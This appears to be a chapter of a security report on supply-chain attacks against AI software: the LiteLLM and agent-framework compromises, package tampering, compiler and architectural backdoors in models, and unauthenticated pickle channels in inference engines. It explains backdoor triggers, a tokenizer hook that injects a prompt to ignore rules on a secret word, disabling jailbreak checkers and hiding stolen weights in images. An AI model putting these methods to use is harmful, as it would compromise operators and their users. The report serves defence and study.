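An attacker hijacked releases from Ultralytics, the company behind recent versions of the YOLO image-recognition software, through its build pipeline. Part of the pipeline started automatically when an outsider proposed a change, and it inserted the name of the outsider's branch (a separate working copy of the code) into a command. The attacker proposed a change from a branch whose name contained commands, and the pipeline ran them. Those commands altered stored files that the pipeline reused for later builds.

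The genuine pipeline then built and published versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 with a cryptocurrency miner inside. Reading the source code on GitHub would not have revealed it. A few days later, an attacker uploaded two more malicious versions with a PyPI token that the project had not revoked. PyPI now warns maintainers about both weaknesses.

### How attackers reached LiteLLM in March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM* describes an earlier breach in which attackers stole a privileged token and gained access to Trivy's release system. Trivy's developers disclosed the breach on March 1 and replaced their credentials but missed some.

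On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to tamper with a ready-made GitHub component that many projects use to run Trivy. These projects select a version of the component by its tag, a label that the component's owner can move. TeamPCP moved nearly all of the tags to malicious code. Pluto Security counts 76 of 77 tags and BoostSecurity (2026) 75 of 76. The group also published a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4. The malicious code copied the keys and passwords from each pipeline that ran it and then let the normal scan proceed, so the pipeline's owner saw nothing wrong.

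LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to scan their own software for flaws. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, their pipeline always installed the newest version of Trivy without verifying it. The malicious version stole LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) dates the theft to March 24. The day before, the attackers had registered a web address resembling LiteLLM's to receive the data their malware would steal.

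On March 24, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. They used the stolen token to upload both directly, so neither version had a matching release on GitHub. In 1.82.7, they put the malware in LiteLLM's gateway code, where it ran only when a program loaded that code. In 1.82.8, they added a startup file that ran the malware whenever Python started.

The malware searched for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and environment settings, where programs often keep API keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to the attackers. It also tried to install a backdoor that checked every five minutes for a new program to run. On machines managed by Kubernetes, software that runs containers across a group of computers, the malware tried to read all the group's stored secrets and install the backdoor on every machine in the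 group.

Snyk points out that pip's integrity checks would have accepted the files. Those checks compare a file's hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, with the hash that PyPI lists. The attackers had uploaded the malicious files with a valid token, so the hashes matched.

### Why a startup file runs without an import

Code in a package normally runs only after a program imports the package. `.pth` files are an exception, because Python reads the ones in site-packages each time it starts. They mainly list extra folders where Python should look for packages, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with the word "import". Some legitimate development tools rely on this.

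The malware in 1.82.8 could therefore run when someone started an unrelated program in the same Python environment. Installers, code editors and automated tests also start Python processes, so it could run before the shop first launched its gateway. According to Snyk, Python's developers had acknowledged the risk of startup files but had not changed the behaviour by the time of the attack.

The attackers made a mistake in this file. It launched the credential stealer as a second Python process, which read the same startup file and launched a third, and so on until the computer ran out of memory.

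### How the bug exposed the malware

Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, received LiteLLM 1.82.8 without choosing to install it. An MCP connector in McMahon's code editor downloaded it as a dependency at 10:58, six minutes after its upload. The computer was soon running about 11,000 Python processes, and McMahon forced it to restart at 11:09.

FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces McMahon's subsequent investigation with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent first labeled the suspicious commands "not malware" and attributed them to a runaway loop in development tools, possibly its own. McMahon kept asking, and at 11:40 a search of the installed packages found the startup file. At 11:58 McMahon had the agent download a fresh copy from PyPI in an isolated container, which confirmed that the file came from the public package. McMahon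 then emailed PyPI and LiteLLM's maintainers, and FutureSearch published a warning at 12:02.

The attackers tried to bury the discussion on LiteLLM's GitHub page. Snyk reports that they posted 88 comments from 73 hijacked accounts within 102 seconds. They also used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close the discussion, so by then they controlled more than the PyPI token. Soon afterwards, PyPI quarantined LiteLLM, which stopped further downloads. LiteLLM's maintainers replaced their keys and accounts. By 15:27 the malicious versions were gone and people could install the package again.

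### How long the March versions were available and whom they harmed

The published estimates differ widely. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the shortest. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* used PyPI's public download records but assumed that the quarantine began at 11:25.

| Source | Time on PyPI | Downloads of the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes | not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
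| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | more than 119,000 |
| Snyk | about 3 hours | not given |

PyPI's figures are the best supported, because PyPI runs the index and imposed the quarantine, and because McMahon's download at 11:58 rules out both of the shorter times. PyPI also puts the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. If the upload was at 10:39, the report came at 11:58, the same minute FutureSearch says it emailed PyPI, and the quarantine began at about 13:11.

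The number of downloads can't be read as the number of victims, because automated pipelines can download the same package many times and 1.82.7 did nothing on machines that never loaded the gateway code. But 69% of the downloads FutureSearch counted were of 1.82.8, the version with the startup file. The share over the whole period was probably higher, since 1.82.8 was the newest version for all but the first 13 minutes.

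Most of those downloads happened because nobody had specified an older version. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs during the attack took whatever version was newest, based on the package's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. LiteLLM's official container image had pinned dependencies, so customers who ran it were safe.

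A much larger estimate of the damage, from the security company CloudSEK, appeared in August. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the attack may have leaked the credentials of over 2,500 organizations and several hundred thousand build pipelines. *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) reported that CloudSEK based the estimate on stolen data the attackers had left in public, and counted about 434,000 pipelines.

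That is more than three times the number of downloads PyPI recorded. Some pipelines may have used copies stored elsewhere, but the total probably includes pipelines that never installed the malicious LiteLLM, such as those that ran the poisoned Trivy. The figure of 2,500 organizations is more plausible, though finding an organization's credentials in stolen data doesn't prove that anyone used them.

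The Trivy breach also led to malicious versions of telnyx, a package for a communications service. They stayed on PyPI for 3 hours 42 minutes. In May, another campaign, called Mini Shai-Hulud, affected more than 170 packages on npm, the main index for JavaScript, and two on PyPI. LiteLLM reported that one of the two PyPI packages was version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, which the French AI company Mistral provides for connecting to its models.

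### LiteLLM again, October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their pipeline with isolated environments, began signing their container images and adopted Trusted Publishers. FutureSearch had argued that Trusted Publishers would have prevented that attack, because stealing a PyPI token would not have been enough and the attackers would have needed to compromise the GitHub pipeline, as an attacker did in October.

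*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May 27, when somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform on which AI agents wrote code and proposed changes on GitHub. LiteLLM's staff quickly noticed the mistake, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

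The agents needed a GitHub token to propose their changes. LiteLLM had given the platform a token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organization, rather than one limited to that task. On October 10 the attacker used the leaked key to enter the platform and copied this token, which gave full control of every LiteLLM repository. Two-factor authentication did not stop the attacker, because GitHub treats such a token as proof that the user has already completed it.

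The attacker then added automated jobs to LiteLLM's internal repositories to collect any secrets the build pipeline could read. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before* (Zanki, 2026) reports that such jobs ran 11 days before the malicious release. The jobs collected the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to model providers.

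The attacker next targeted the repository that controls LiteLLM's releases, to make it fetch the package from a malicious repository. The attacker first proposed this as an ordinary change but could not get it approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restriction that blocked it and made the change directly.

A release still needed one person to start it and another to approve it. LiteLLM normally approved releases from a special account locked to a physical device in its office. That week it had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang points out that the attacker could have removed the rule with the owner's token alone. The two engineers' tokens mainly made the release look normal in GitHub's records.

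Version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on October 21, and LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00. The PyPI release was frozen by 13:23. The container images were removed by 14:20, after LiteLLM had woken the people with access to them. The official images had been safe in March, but this time they were malicious too. LiteLLM said its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the release, so a valid signature would have confirmed only that it came from LiteLLM.

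Like the March malware, LiteLLM 1.107.0 used a `.pth` file to steal credentials. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes a backdoor in a second file, `sitecustomize.py`, which Python also runs automatically at startup.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals can run models on such accounts at the owners' expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. Five days after the release, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, but Martin describes the October attacker as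 unidentified.

LiteLLM removed all but one account from its GitHub organization while it investigated, and it began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers. In November it stopped signing releases with a stored key. Attackers now have no signing key to steal, but this change would not have prevented the October attack, in which LiteLLM's own pipeline did the signing.

### Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026

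Less than four weeks later, an attacker published malicious versions of `agent-framework`, Microsoft's library for building agents. According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC on November 17, and version 1.26.2 followed 33 minutes later. Both were unavailable by about 21:20. The package averages about 190,000 downloads a month, or roughly 200 every 45 minutes, so this attack probably reached far fewer machines than either attack on LiteLLM. Nobody has published a download count for the malicious versions.

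OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) reports that both versions came from Microsoft's legitimate publisher account on PyPI, so a user who checked the package's name and publisher would have found nothing wrong. The second version appeared after PyPI had quarantined the first, which suggests that the attacker still had publishing access. OpenSourceMalware thinks a compromised account is likely. It is unclear whether the attacker stole a publishing token, as in March, or took over the release process, as in October.

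This malware also started from a `.pth` file, but it included a check that stopped it from running twice. It therefore lacked the bug that had crashed McMahon's computer and exposed the first LiteLLM attack.

Besides collecting stored passwords, the malware requested temporary tokens from GitHub's build system and from Microsoft's cloud and build services. Cloud services often let a program request such a token from the machine it runs on, so that developers don't have to keep a permanent password there. PyPI recommends short-lived publishing tokens partly because a stolen one soon becomes useless. But an attacker who receives a fresh token immediately can use it before it expires, and malware that stays on the machine can request another.

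OpenSourceMalware found that version 1.26.2 installed nothing outside site-packages, so deleting its files would stop it from running again. The shop would still have to replace every credential that the affected machine could reach.

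## Tampered code that weakens the model and leaves the computer alone

The malware in LiteLLM collected passwords and sent them to the attackers. Security software can detect both steps because a program must make system calls to read files and open network connections. Gao and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker uses one of the routes in the previous section to take over a package that an AI service depends on, then adds code that changes only how the model behaves. The program makes no system calls or connections unusual for an AI service, so ordinary malware detection finds nothing suspicious.

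### How one package can change another

While a Python program runs, any package in it can make the name of another package's function refer to different code. A malicious package in the shop's engine can load PyTorch before the engine does and replace a PyTorch function with its own version. Python normally loads each package only once per process, so the engine receives the altered PyTorch. The PyTorch files on disk haven't changed, so their hashes still match.

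A malicious package gains further access when another program calls one of its functions. Python lets a function inspect the chain of functions that called it and change their local variables, including ones they never passed to it. Gao and colleagues demonstrate both in a few lines of code, and add that an attacker could hide the code in a compiled extension without publishing its source.

### Hidden triggers and an unsafe way to shrink images

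In one demonstration, the malicious package replaces the function that runs an image classifier. The replacement normally returns the original function's answer. If a few pixels in the image have secret values, it returns an answer the attacker chose. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

For a language model, the package replaces the tokenizer and adds a sentence to the prompt that tells the model to ignore its rules if the user mentions a secret word. A customer who knew the word could then ask the shop's agent for an undeserved refund. A filter that checks the customer's message before tokenization would find only an ordinary word. A refund limit in the refund tool's code would still apply.

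Another demonstration targets the step that shrinks a photo to the model's input size. A safe method averages all the pixels in each small area. The nearest-neighbour method keeps only one pixel from each area, so an attacker can alter just the pixels that will be kept. The model then receives a different picture from the one a person sees in the full photo. The malicious package makes the name of the safe method refer to the nearest-neighbour one. The developer's code still uses the safe method's name, and a reviewer who had never heard of this attack would probably see a harmless change of settings.

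The package can also switch off defences. Some services send each prompt to a checker that looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules. The package can replace the prompt with a harmless one before the service encrypts it and sends it to the checker. The group also sketches a change to the calculation that some services use to detect attempts to copy a model. This change doesn't alter the model's predicted labels.

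Later papers add other targets. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) considers a compromised library that manipulates the random numbers machine-learning systems rely on. This could make a model less accurate, less private or less fair. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) applies the idea of manipulating random numbers to image generators. *(A)iSpy* (2026) looks at extensions that let outside packages help optimize and run a model in programs such as ONNX Runtime.

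### Leaking a model through its own images

A package inside the engine can read the model's weights, and Gao and colleagues suggest it could send them out hidden in the service's normal output. Each pixel of a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue. Changing the last bit of a value alters the colour too little for anyone to see, so each value can carry one hidden bit. An image of 256 by 256 pixels can hide 3 × 256 × 256 = 196,608 bits, or about 24 KB. The package would add this data only to images requested with a secret trigger.

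A model with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up about 14 GB, so the attacker would need roughly 570,000 images. At one image a second and four cents an image, collecting them would take about six and a half days and cost about $23,000. Images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels hold sixteen times as much data, which reduces the number needed to about 36,000. The theft is therefore possible at a large commercial service with many customers, but a limit on requests per account would slow it considerably. It also fails if the service compresses its images as ordinary JPEGs, because compression destroys most of the hidden bits.

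Gao and colleagues say that a language model could return its weights as text. That would be much slower and easier to notice. A reply of 3,000 ordinary characters holds about 2 KB, so sending 14 GB of weights would take more than six million replies, and all of them would appear as gibberish in the service's logs.

The method suits smaller targets better. A classifier with 25 million parameters would fit in about 2,000 of the small images, and a single image could hold a couple of hundred API keys. The method would also work on a server that cannot open outgoing connections, because the service still has to deliver its images to customers.

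### Backdoors that appear when a compiler runs

Many operators run a model through a compiler before they deploy it. The compiler translates the model into fast code for a particular processor, merging and reordering calculations. Operators usually inspect the model before this step, but their customers use the compiled version.

Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022, *ImpNet*) altered TVM, a widely used compiler, so that it added a trigger detector to every model it compiled. If the detector found the trigger, the model gave the attacker's answer. The image trigger was a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in which some colour values differed from the rest by a single step. A patch hidden in a cat's paw made a classifier label the cat as a lion. The text trigger was a particular pattern of distances between uses of the word "and". This pattern did not appear anywhere in Wikipedia. Both triggers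 worked every time, and the detectors did not reduce accuracy on normal inputs.

Inspecting the training data, weights or architecture can't reveal this backdoor, because it doesn't exist until the compiler runs. Finding it by testing the compiled model is also impractical, because the image trigger is one of 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns. When Clifford and colleagues examined a compiled language model with a reverse-engineering tool, they found about 600 extra lines in a function of 12,000. They considered such a search practical only for someone who already knew how the attack worked.

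An attacker doesn't always need to tamper with the compiler. Computers round their results, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Compilers change the order to save time, so a compiled model's outputs differ very slightly from the original's. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, trained models to exploit that difference. They split a model in two after its first few calculations and chose a threshold that the first part's output exceeded only if the model had been compiled and the input contained a trigger. They then trained the second part to give the attacker's answer whenever the first part's output exceeded the threshold.

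The group tested six image models with three unmodified compilers on two kinds of processor. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors rated the models about the same as clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked on 96.6% to 100% of inputs. Success varied widely when the attacker and the victim used different compilers, so the attacker has to prepare the model for a compiler that the victim will probably use.

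Chen and colleagues also searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face for patterns that changed the model's answer only after compilation, and found them in 31. The patterns covered large parts of the image, and the search was designed to find inputs for which the model's top answers were nearly tied. The result is better evidence that compilation can change the answer in a near tie than that a third of popular models contain anything like a backdoor.

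Large language models have the same weakness. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered seven open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters so that a trigger word activated a backdoor only after the operator switched on a common speed optimization. The attack's average success rate ranged from 61.7% to 95.4%, depending on the optimization. The tests used yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an agent should call a tool, so they don't show how well the attack would control a long conversation. In both this attack and Chen and colleagues', the attacker does change the weights, but inspectors miss the backdoor because they test the model in the slower mode, where it behaves well.

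### Backdoors built into the architecture

An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the model's architecture. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues added a path from the input image straight to a late layer. A fixed formula on that path gave almost zero for normal images and a huge number for any image with a small checkerboard in the corner, which outweighed the signal from the rest of the network. The trigger cut accuracy on a ten-category test from 80.2% to 10.0%, the level of random guessing.

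The formula has no weights for training to change, so the backdoor survives even when a user retrains the model from scratch on different data. The group retrained one model to recognize celebrities, and it labelled every face with the checkerboard as Will Smith. But the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the model would give, and an inspector could look for the direct path from input to output.

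Later designs give the attacker more control. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) edited the computation graph (the list of calculations stored in the model file) of two small language models. A secret phrase then made the models answer harmful requests that they had always refused. It worked in 62% of cases for one model and 70% for the other. The edit did not change the learned weights, so checking the weights alone would not reveal it.

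The attack with the most serious consequences for a business exploits batching, in which an inference engine processes several users' requests together to save time. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, added a few operations that copy data from one user's place in the batch to another's. An attacker who includes the trigger in a request can receive another user's answer or replace it. Both attacks work every time the trigger is active, because they only copy memory. To learn what the other user asked, the attacker must first make the model repeat the question, which worked in 93% to 100% of tests on three language models with the best settings. At the shop, a stranger could read replies about other people's orders, but could not choose whose.

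### Whether an attacker would choose this over stealing passwords

All of these attacks are demonstrations. Gao and colleagues give code sketches and report no success rates, while the other groups measured success rates in laboratories, mostly on small models. Four of the papers, including *ImpNet* and the one on the first architectural backdoor, share an author, Ilia Shumailov, so their findings are not fully independent. But separate groups led by Chen, Schulz and Wang reached similar conclusions.

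Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real supply-chain attacks on machine-learning frameworks have targeted the computer rather than the model. The attacks described in the previous section mostly stole credentials. The closest case to sabotage they mention is from 2024, when ByteDance, TikTok's owner, dismissed an intern for sabotaging an AI project, but that involved an insider rather than a hijacked dependency. Few operators look for tampering that weakens a model, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

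An attacker who controls a dependency can usually steal credentials as well, and most criminals would probably prefer to, because credentials are quick to copy and useful against almost any victim. To profit from a weakened model, the attacker must know what the service does and send it the right inputs before anyone replaces the package.

Tampering with the model makes more sense than stealing credentials for an attacker who wants one particular service to fail unnoticed for months, such as a fraudster who wants false claims approved. It would also suit an attacker whose victim blocks outgoing connections. Malware that steals credentials could also leave a backdoor in the model for later use, and replacing every password would not remove it.

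### Safeguards and their limits

Gao and colleagues recommend analysing the source code of every package a service uses, including indirect dependencies, for attempts to replace another package's functions or change its variables. They believe packages rarely do this, so an expert could examine each case. The expert would need to understand attacks on models as well as ordinary security. Disguised code might show its purpose only when it runs, and a compiled extension may have no published source. The analysis also has to cover the files people install, not just the code on GitHub, as the March attack on LiteLLM showed.

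Human reviewers may miss most of this tampering. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a small study in which 14 people compared clean and backdoored code for two models. Most preferred the backdoored version of each. After the researchers warned them that a backdoor might be present, only one person found one, and only in one of the models.

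Gao and colleagues reject having the program check its own functions against trusted copies while it runs, because the malicious package could alter the check or the copies. They consider using a separate program to inspect the memory too complicated. Instead, they encourage developers of critical applications to move machine-learning packages from Python to compiled languages, which have more security features. That would mean rewriting a lot of software, and libraries in the same process would still share memory. Running risky packages in separate processes gives stronger protection. For example, the shop could decode customers' photos in a process that has no access to the model or to other customers' messages.

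Compiler attacks need other remedies. Clifford and colleagues advise people with safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that they can't verify. They also considered running every input twice, adding a little random noise the second time to destroy the trigger, and comparing the answers. This doubles the computation, and a more robust trigger could still work despite the noise. Wang and colleagues tried three defences against backdoors that depend on rounding, and the best reduced the success rate to 2% or less. Chen and colleagues tried further training, which was less effective. It reduced the success rate from 100% to 24% on one ten-category model and 18% on another, whereas a clean model would give the attacker's answer about 10% of the time.

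Schulz and colleagues propose a public register of hashes that cover a model's whole computation graph as well as its weights. A user could detect any change to a registered model, but not a backdoor inserted by its original publisher. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that existing integrity checks rarely cover templates and configuration data.

The batching attack has the most rigorous defence. Küchler and colleagues wrote a program that traces which users' data can affect each part of a model's output, and can prove that no user's data reaches another's answer. They ran it on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe and found leaks in 269, all apparently accidental and caused by a method of compressing numbers that uses values from the whole batch. It reached neither result for the other 1,050, partly because it needs fixed input sizes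 and a rule for every operation in the model. Each proof covers only one set of input sizes. The program also assumes that the compiler and the serving software work correctly, so it would not detect *ImpNet* or a malicious Python package.

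## Inference engines and clusters that trust their own network

The software that serves a large model runs on several machines, which exchange messages while computing each answer. In many inference engines, anyone who could reach the ports for those messages could run code on the machines without needing a password, an altered model or a malicious package.

### Why a model needs several machines

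A model with 400 billion 16-bit parameters takes up about 800 GB. A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has only 640 GB of GPU memory, so this model needs at least two servers. The engine can use tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across the GPUs. The GPUs must then combine their partial results at every layer for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes. In pipeline parallelism, each machine instead holds a run of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next.

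Some operators also use one set of machines to read prompts and another to write replies. Reading a prompt produces a key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that the model reuses for each new token. The machine that read the prompt has to send this cache to the one that writes the reply. An operator can also keep caches on a separate server, so that if every conversation begins with the same long instructions, the engine has to process them only once.

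The machines therefore exchange large arrays of numbers, along with short control messages that specify which request a worker should handle next or where to find a cache. Most of the flaws in this section involve the control messages.

### Why the channels have no login

vLLM's *Security* gives a reason for the openness of PyTorch's module for spreading work across machines, which vLLM uses. The module accepts connections from anywhere, sends messages unencrypted and omits authorization for performance reasons.

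That reason is convincing for the large arrays, because a delay at every layer would slow down every word the model generates, but it is weaker for control messages, which are short and quick to check.

Convenience probably mattered as much as speed. Many engines send control messages with ZeroMQ, a library that passes messages between programs. Its Python version has a function that receives any Python object in one line of code, but the function uses pickle, which lets the sender run code on the receiver. This is harmless while every sender is part of the same system. ZeroMQ can authenticate connections, but developers have to turn that on and give every machine a key.

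Developers also have to decide where a program listens for connections. It can accept them only from the same machine (through the localhost address), from one chosen network, or from every network the machine is on. Listening on every network is the easiest choice for a cluster, because the developer can't know the operator's addresses in advance. On a rented cloud server, this can include the public internet unless a firewall blocks it.

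### ShadowMQ

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security noticed that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its models, read pickle data from ZeroMQ sockets that required no login. A socket is a program's end of a network connection. The researchers later found nearly identical code in five other projects and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

| Project | CVE | Response by November 2025 |
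|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the old engine unrepaired; a new engine was already the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added message authentication codes in version 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact format for plain data |
| SGLang | none | Incomplete fixes |
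| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | none | No fix |

Oligo Security attributes the vulnerability's spread to copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang is labeled at the top as adapted from vLLM, and Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence of copying is thinner for the other projects. Oligo Security found the problem first in Llama Stack, but it doesn't show that vLLM's or NVIDIA's developers copied Meta's code. Those developers may have chosen the same function because it was convenient.

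In vLLM, the secondary machines connect to the primary one and unpickle whatever it sends, according to the maintainers' advisory reproduced in SecAlerts' *GHSA-9pcc-gvx5-r5wm* (2025). An attacker therefore had to control the primary machine already or redirect traffic on the local network. This made the flaw mainly a way to spread from one machine to the rest, whereas ShadowMQ is usually described as a direct way in for outsiders.

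vLLM's maintainers decided not to repair this flaw, although Oligo Security lists it as fixed. They considered the repair "fairly invasive" and the affected setup uncommon, and the old engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0. Operators who had turned it back on remained vulnerable and had to rely on a secure network. The maintainers later removed the old engine in version 0.11.0.

The other remedies give different amounts of protection. A message authentication code is a short value calculated from the message and a secret key, so the receiver can reject messages from anyone without the key. TensorRT-LLM uses one to keep strangers out, but an intruder who takes over one worker gets the key and can send malicious pickle data to the others. JSON and msgpack protect against that intruder too, as long as the program treats the decoded message only as data.

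The Hacker News gives two severity scores for the Llama Stack flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. Scores for flaws in internal channels often differ like this because they depend heavily on whether the scorer expects outsiders to be able to reach the channel.

### The same mistake in new channels

vLLM had similar trouble with Mooncake, a system for moving key-value caches between machines. OSV's *CVE-2025-29783* (2025) describes pickle data arriving over ZeroMQ on every network interface, which vLLM's developers fixed in version 0.8.0. About six weeks later, OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) reported another flaw of this kind in the same integration, with a severity of 9.8 and a fix in version 0.8.5.

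SGLang has the longest record of such flaws. In March 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, described two more SGLang channels that accepted pickle data without a login. One served the multimodal generation feature (CVE-2026-3059), and the other carried work between machines that encode inputs (CVE-2026-3060). Version 0.5.10 fixed both.

In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described another pickle socket (CVE-2026-7301), in the scheduler for multimodal generation. The socket listened on every interface by default. CERT/CC had notified the project on April 2 but received no reply, and no patch was available when it published the warning. The same happened in July with CVE-2026-14890, in a backup system for models made of many specialized parts. Action1's *CVE-2026-14890* now lists a patch and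 reports no verified public exploitation.

These flaws had separate CVE numbers and fixes but a common cause. Cullen, who writes CERT/CC's notes on SGLang, wrote in one that the setting that lets SGLang's processes exchange pickle data was still on by default. Changing that default would probably have protected more operators than fixing one socket at a time.

It would not have prevented a flaw from October 2026 that didn't involve pickle. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026), SGLang's optional debugging server accepted a filter from anyone and evaluated it as Python code. An attacker could escape SGLang's restrictions on what that code could do. The first affected version was 0.5.10, which repaired the flaws from March.

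Smaller engines had similar flaws in 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) describes a coordinating server in LightLLM that unpickled messages from anyone who could connect. CipherWatch's *KTransformers AI Inference Framework Exposes Unauthenticated RCE via Pickle Deserialization* (2026) reports that the KTransformers scheduler unpickled unauthenticated messages arriving on any network interface.

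The third engine, LMDeploy, checked that each message was of the expected type. But VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that the check ran only after pickle had decoded the message, when any malicious code had already run. HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* adds that a caller could tell the engine which other machine to connect to. An attacker could therefore make the engine fetch the malicious message, so blocking incoming connections to the ZeroMQ port would not have been enough. LMDeploy's developers replaced pickle with JSON in version 0.16.0.

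### LMCache, October 2026

LMCache is an open-source program that stores key-value caches for engines such as vLLM. In its multiprocess mode, it runs as a separate server that several workers share. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports a flaw, found by Yuval Moravchick of JFrog, that lets an attacker run code on this server with a single message and no login. JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on October 7, almost a year after the first affected version was released and before a fix was available.

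LMCache had used msgpack for these messages, the format that Modular's developers chose to fix ShadowMQ. But msgpack lets developers define extra data types, and LMCache's developers had defined one that contained pickle data. Software that uses a safe format can therefore still be unsafe, and knowing only that LMCache used msgpack would not have revealed the problem.

By default, the server listened only on localhost, so other machines couldn't reach it. But LMCache's Kubernetes example made it listen on every interface, and the official container images ran it as root. JFrog's severity score of 9.8 applies to servers that other machines can reach. The flaw didn't affect operators who ran LMCache inside a single vLLM process, which doesn't open the port.

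OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), in an entry dated October 16, reports that version 0.5.6 fixed the flaw. The developers replaced the pickle type with a list of permitted data types. They also changed the example to listen on localhost and the containers to run without root privileges, two changes that would also limit the damage from future flaws.

A GitHub user opened six more reports about LMCache the day before JFrog's disclosure. The user alleged, among other things, that strangers could read cached data belonging to different customers of a shared server. The maintainers had not confirmed any of the six reports when The Hacker News published its article.

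### A skipped memory check in llama.cpp

Many people use llama.cpp to run models on their own computers. Its optional remote procedure call (RPC) server lets one machine use the memory and processors of others. The server doesn't use pickle, but as a C++ program it is prone to the kind of memory error that affected PyTorch's weights-only loader.

On November 26, 2026, the security company VulnCheck disclosed CVE-2026-137567 in this server. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that a client can ask the server to copy one tensor over another. The server should first check that the destination lies inside the memory set aside for it, but it skipped this check if the client described the destination as a tensor with no elements. It still made the copy, so the client could choose where in memory to write and could crash the server or take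 control of it.

The flaw affected builds b11450 to b12657, and the developers released a fix two days before disclosure. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives a severity of 9.3 under the newest version of CVSS, and Faisal gives 9.8. Neither found any reports of attacks. Users who run llama.cpp on a single machine and have never started the RPC server are unaffected.

The server had a similar flaw earlier. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*, versions before b8492 skipped all bounds checks on a tensor if one of its fields was zero. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) describes a different error, in which the server kept using memory it had already released. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) repeats a claim that the fix for CVE-2026-34159 left other fields of the message unchecked. The project's issue tracker automatically closed the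 report making this claim because nobody had responded.

The November flaw first appeared in a much later build than the one that fixed CVE-2026-34159, so it was probably a new mistake. Given this record, operators should follow the warning in the project's documentation, which describes the RPC server as "fragile and insecure" and says never to run it on an open network.

### NVIDIA Triton, 2025

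The attacks described so far need access to an internal port. In August 2025, the security company Wiz published an attack on Triton, NVIDIA's general-purpose inference server, that used only the interface ordinary clients use to send requests.

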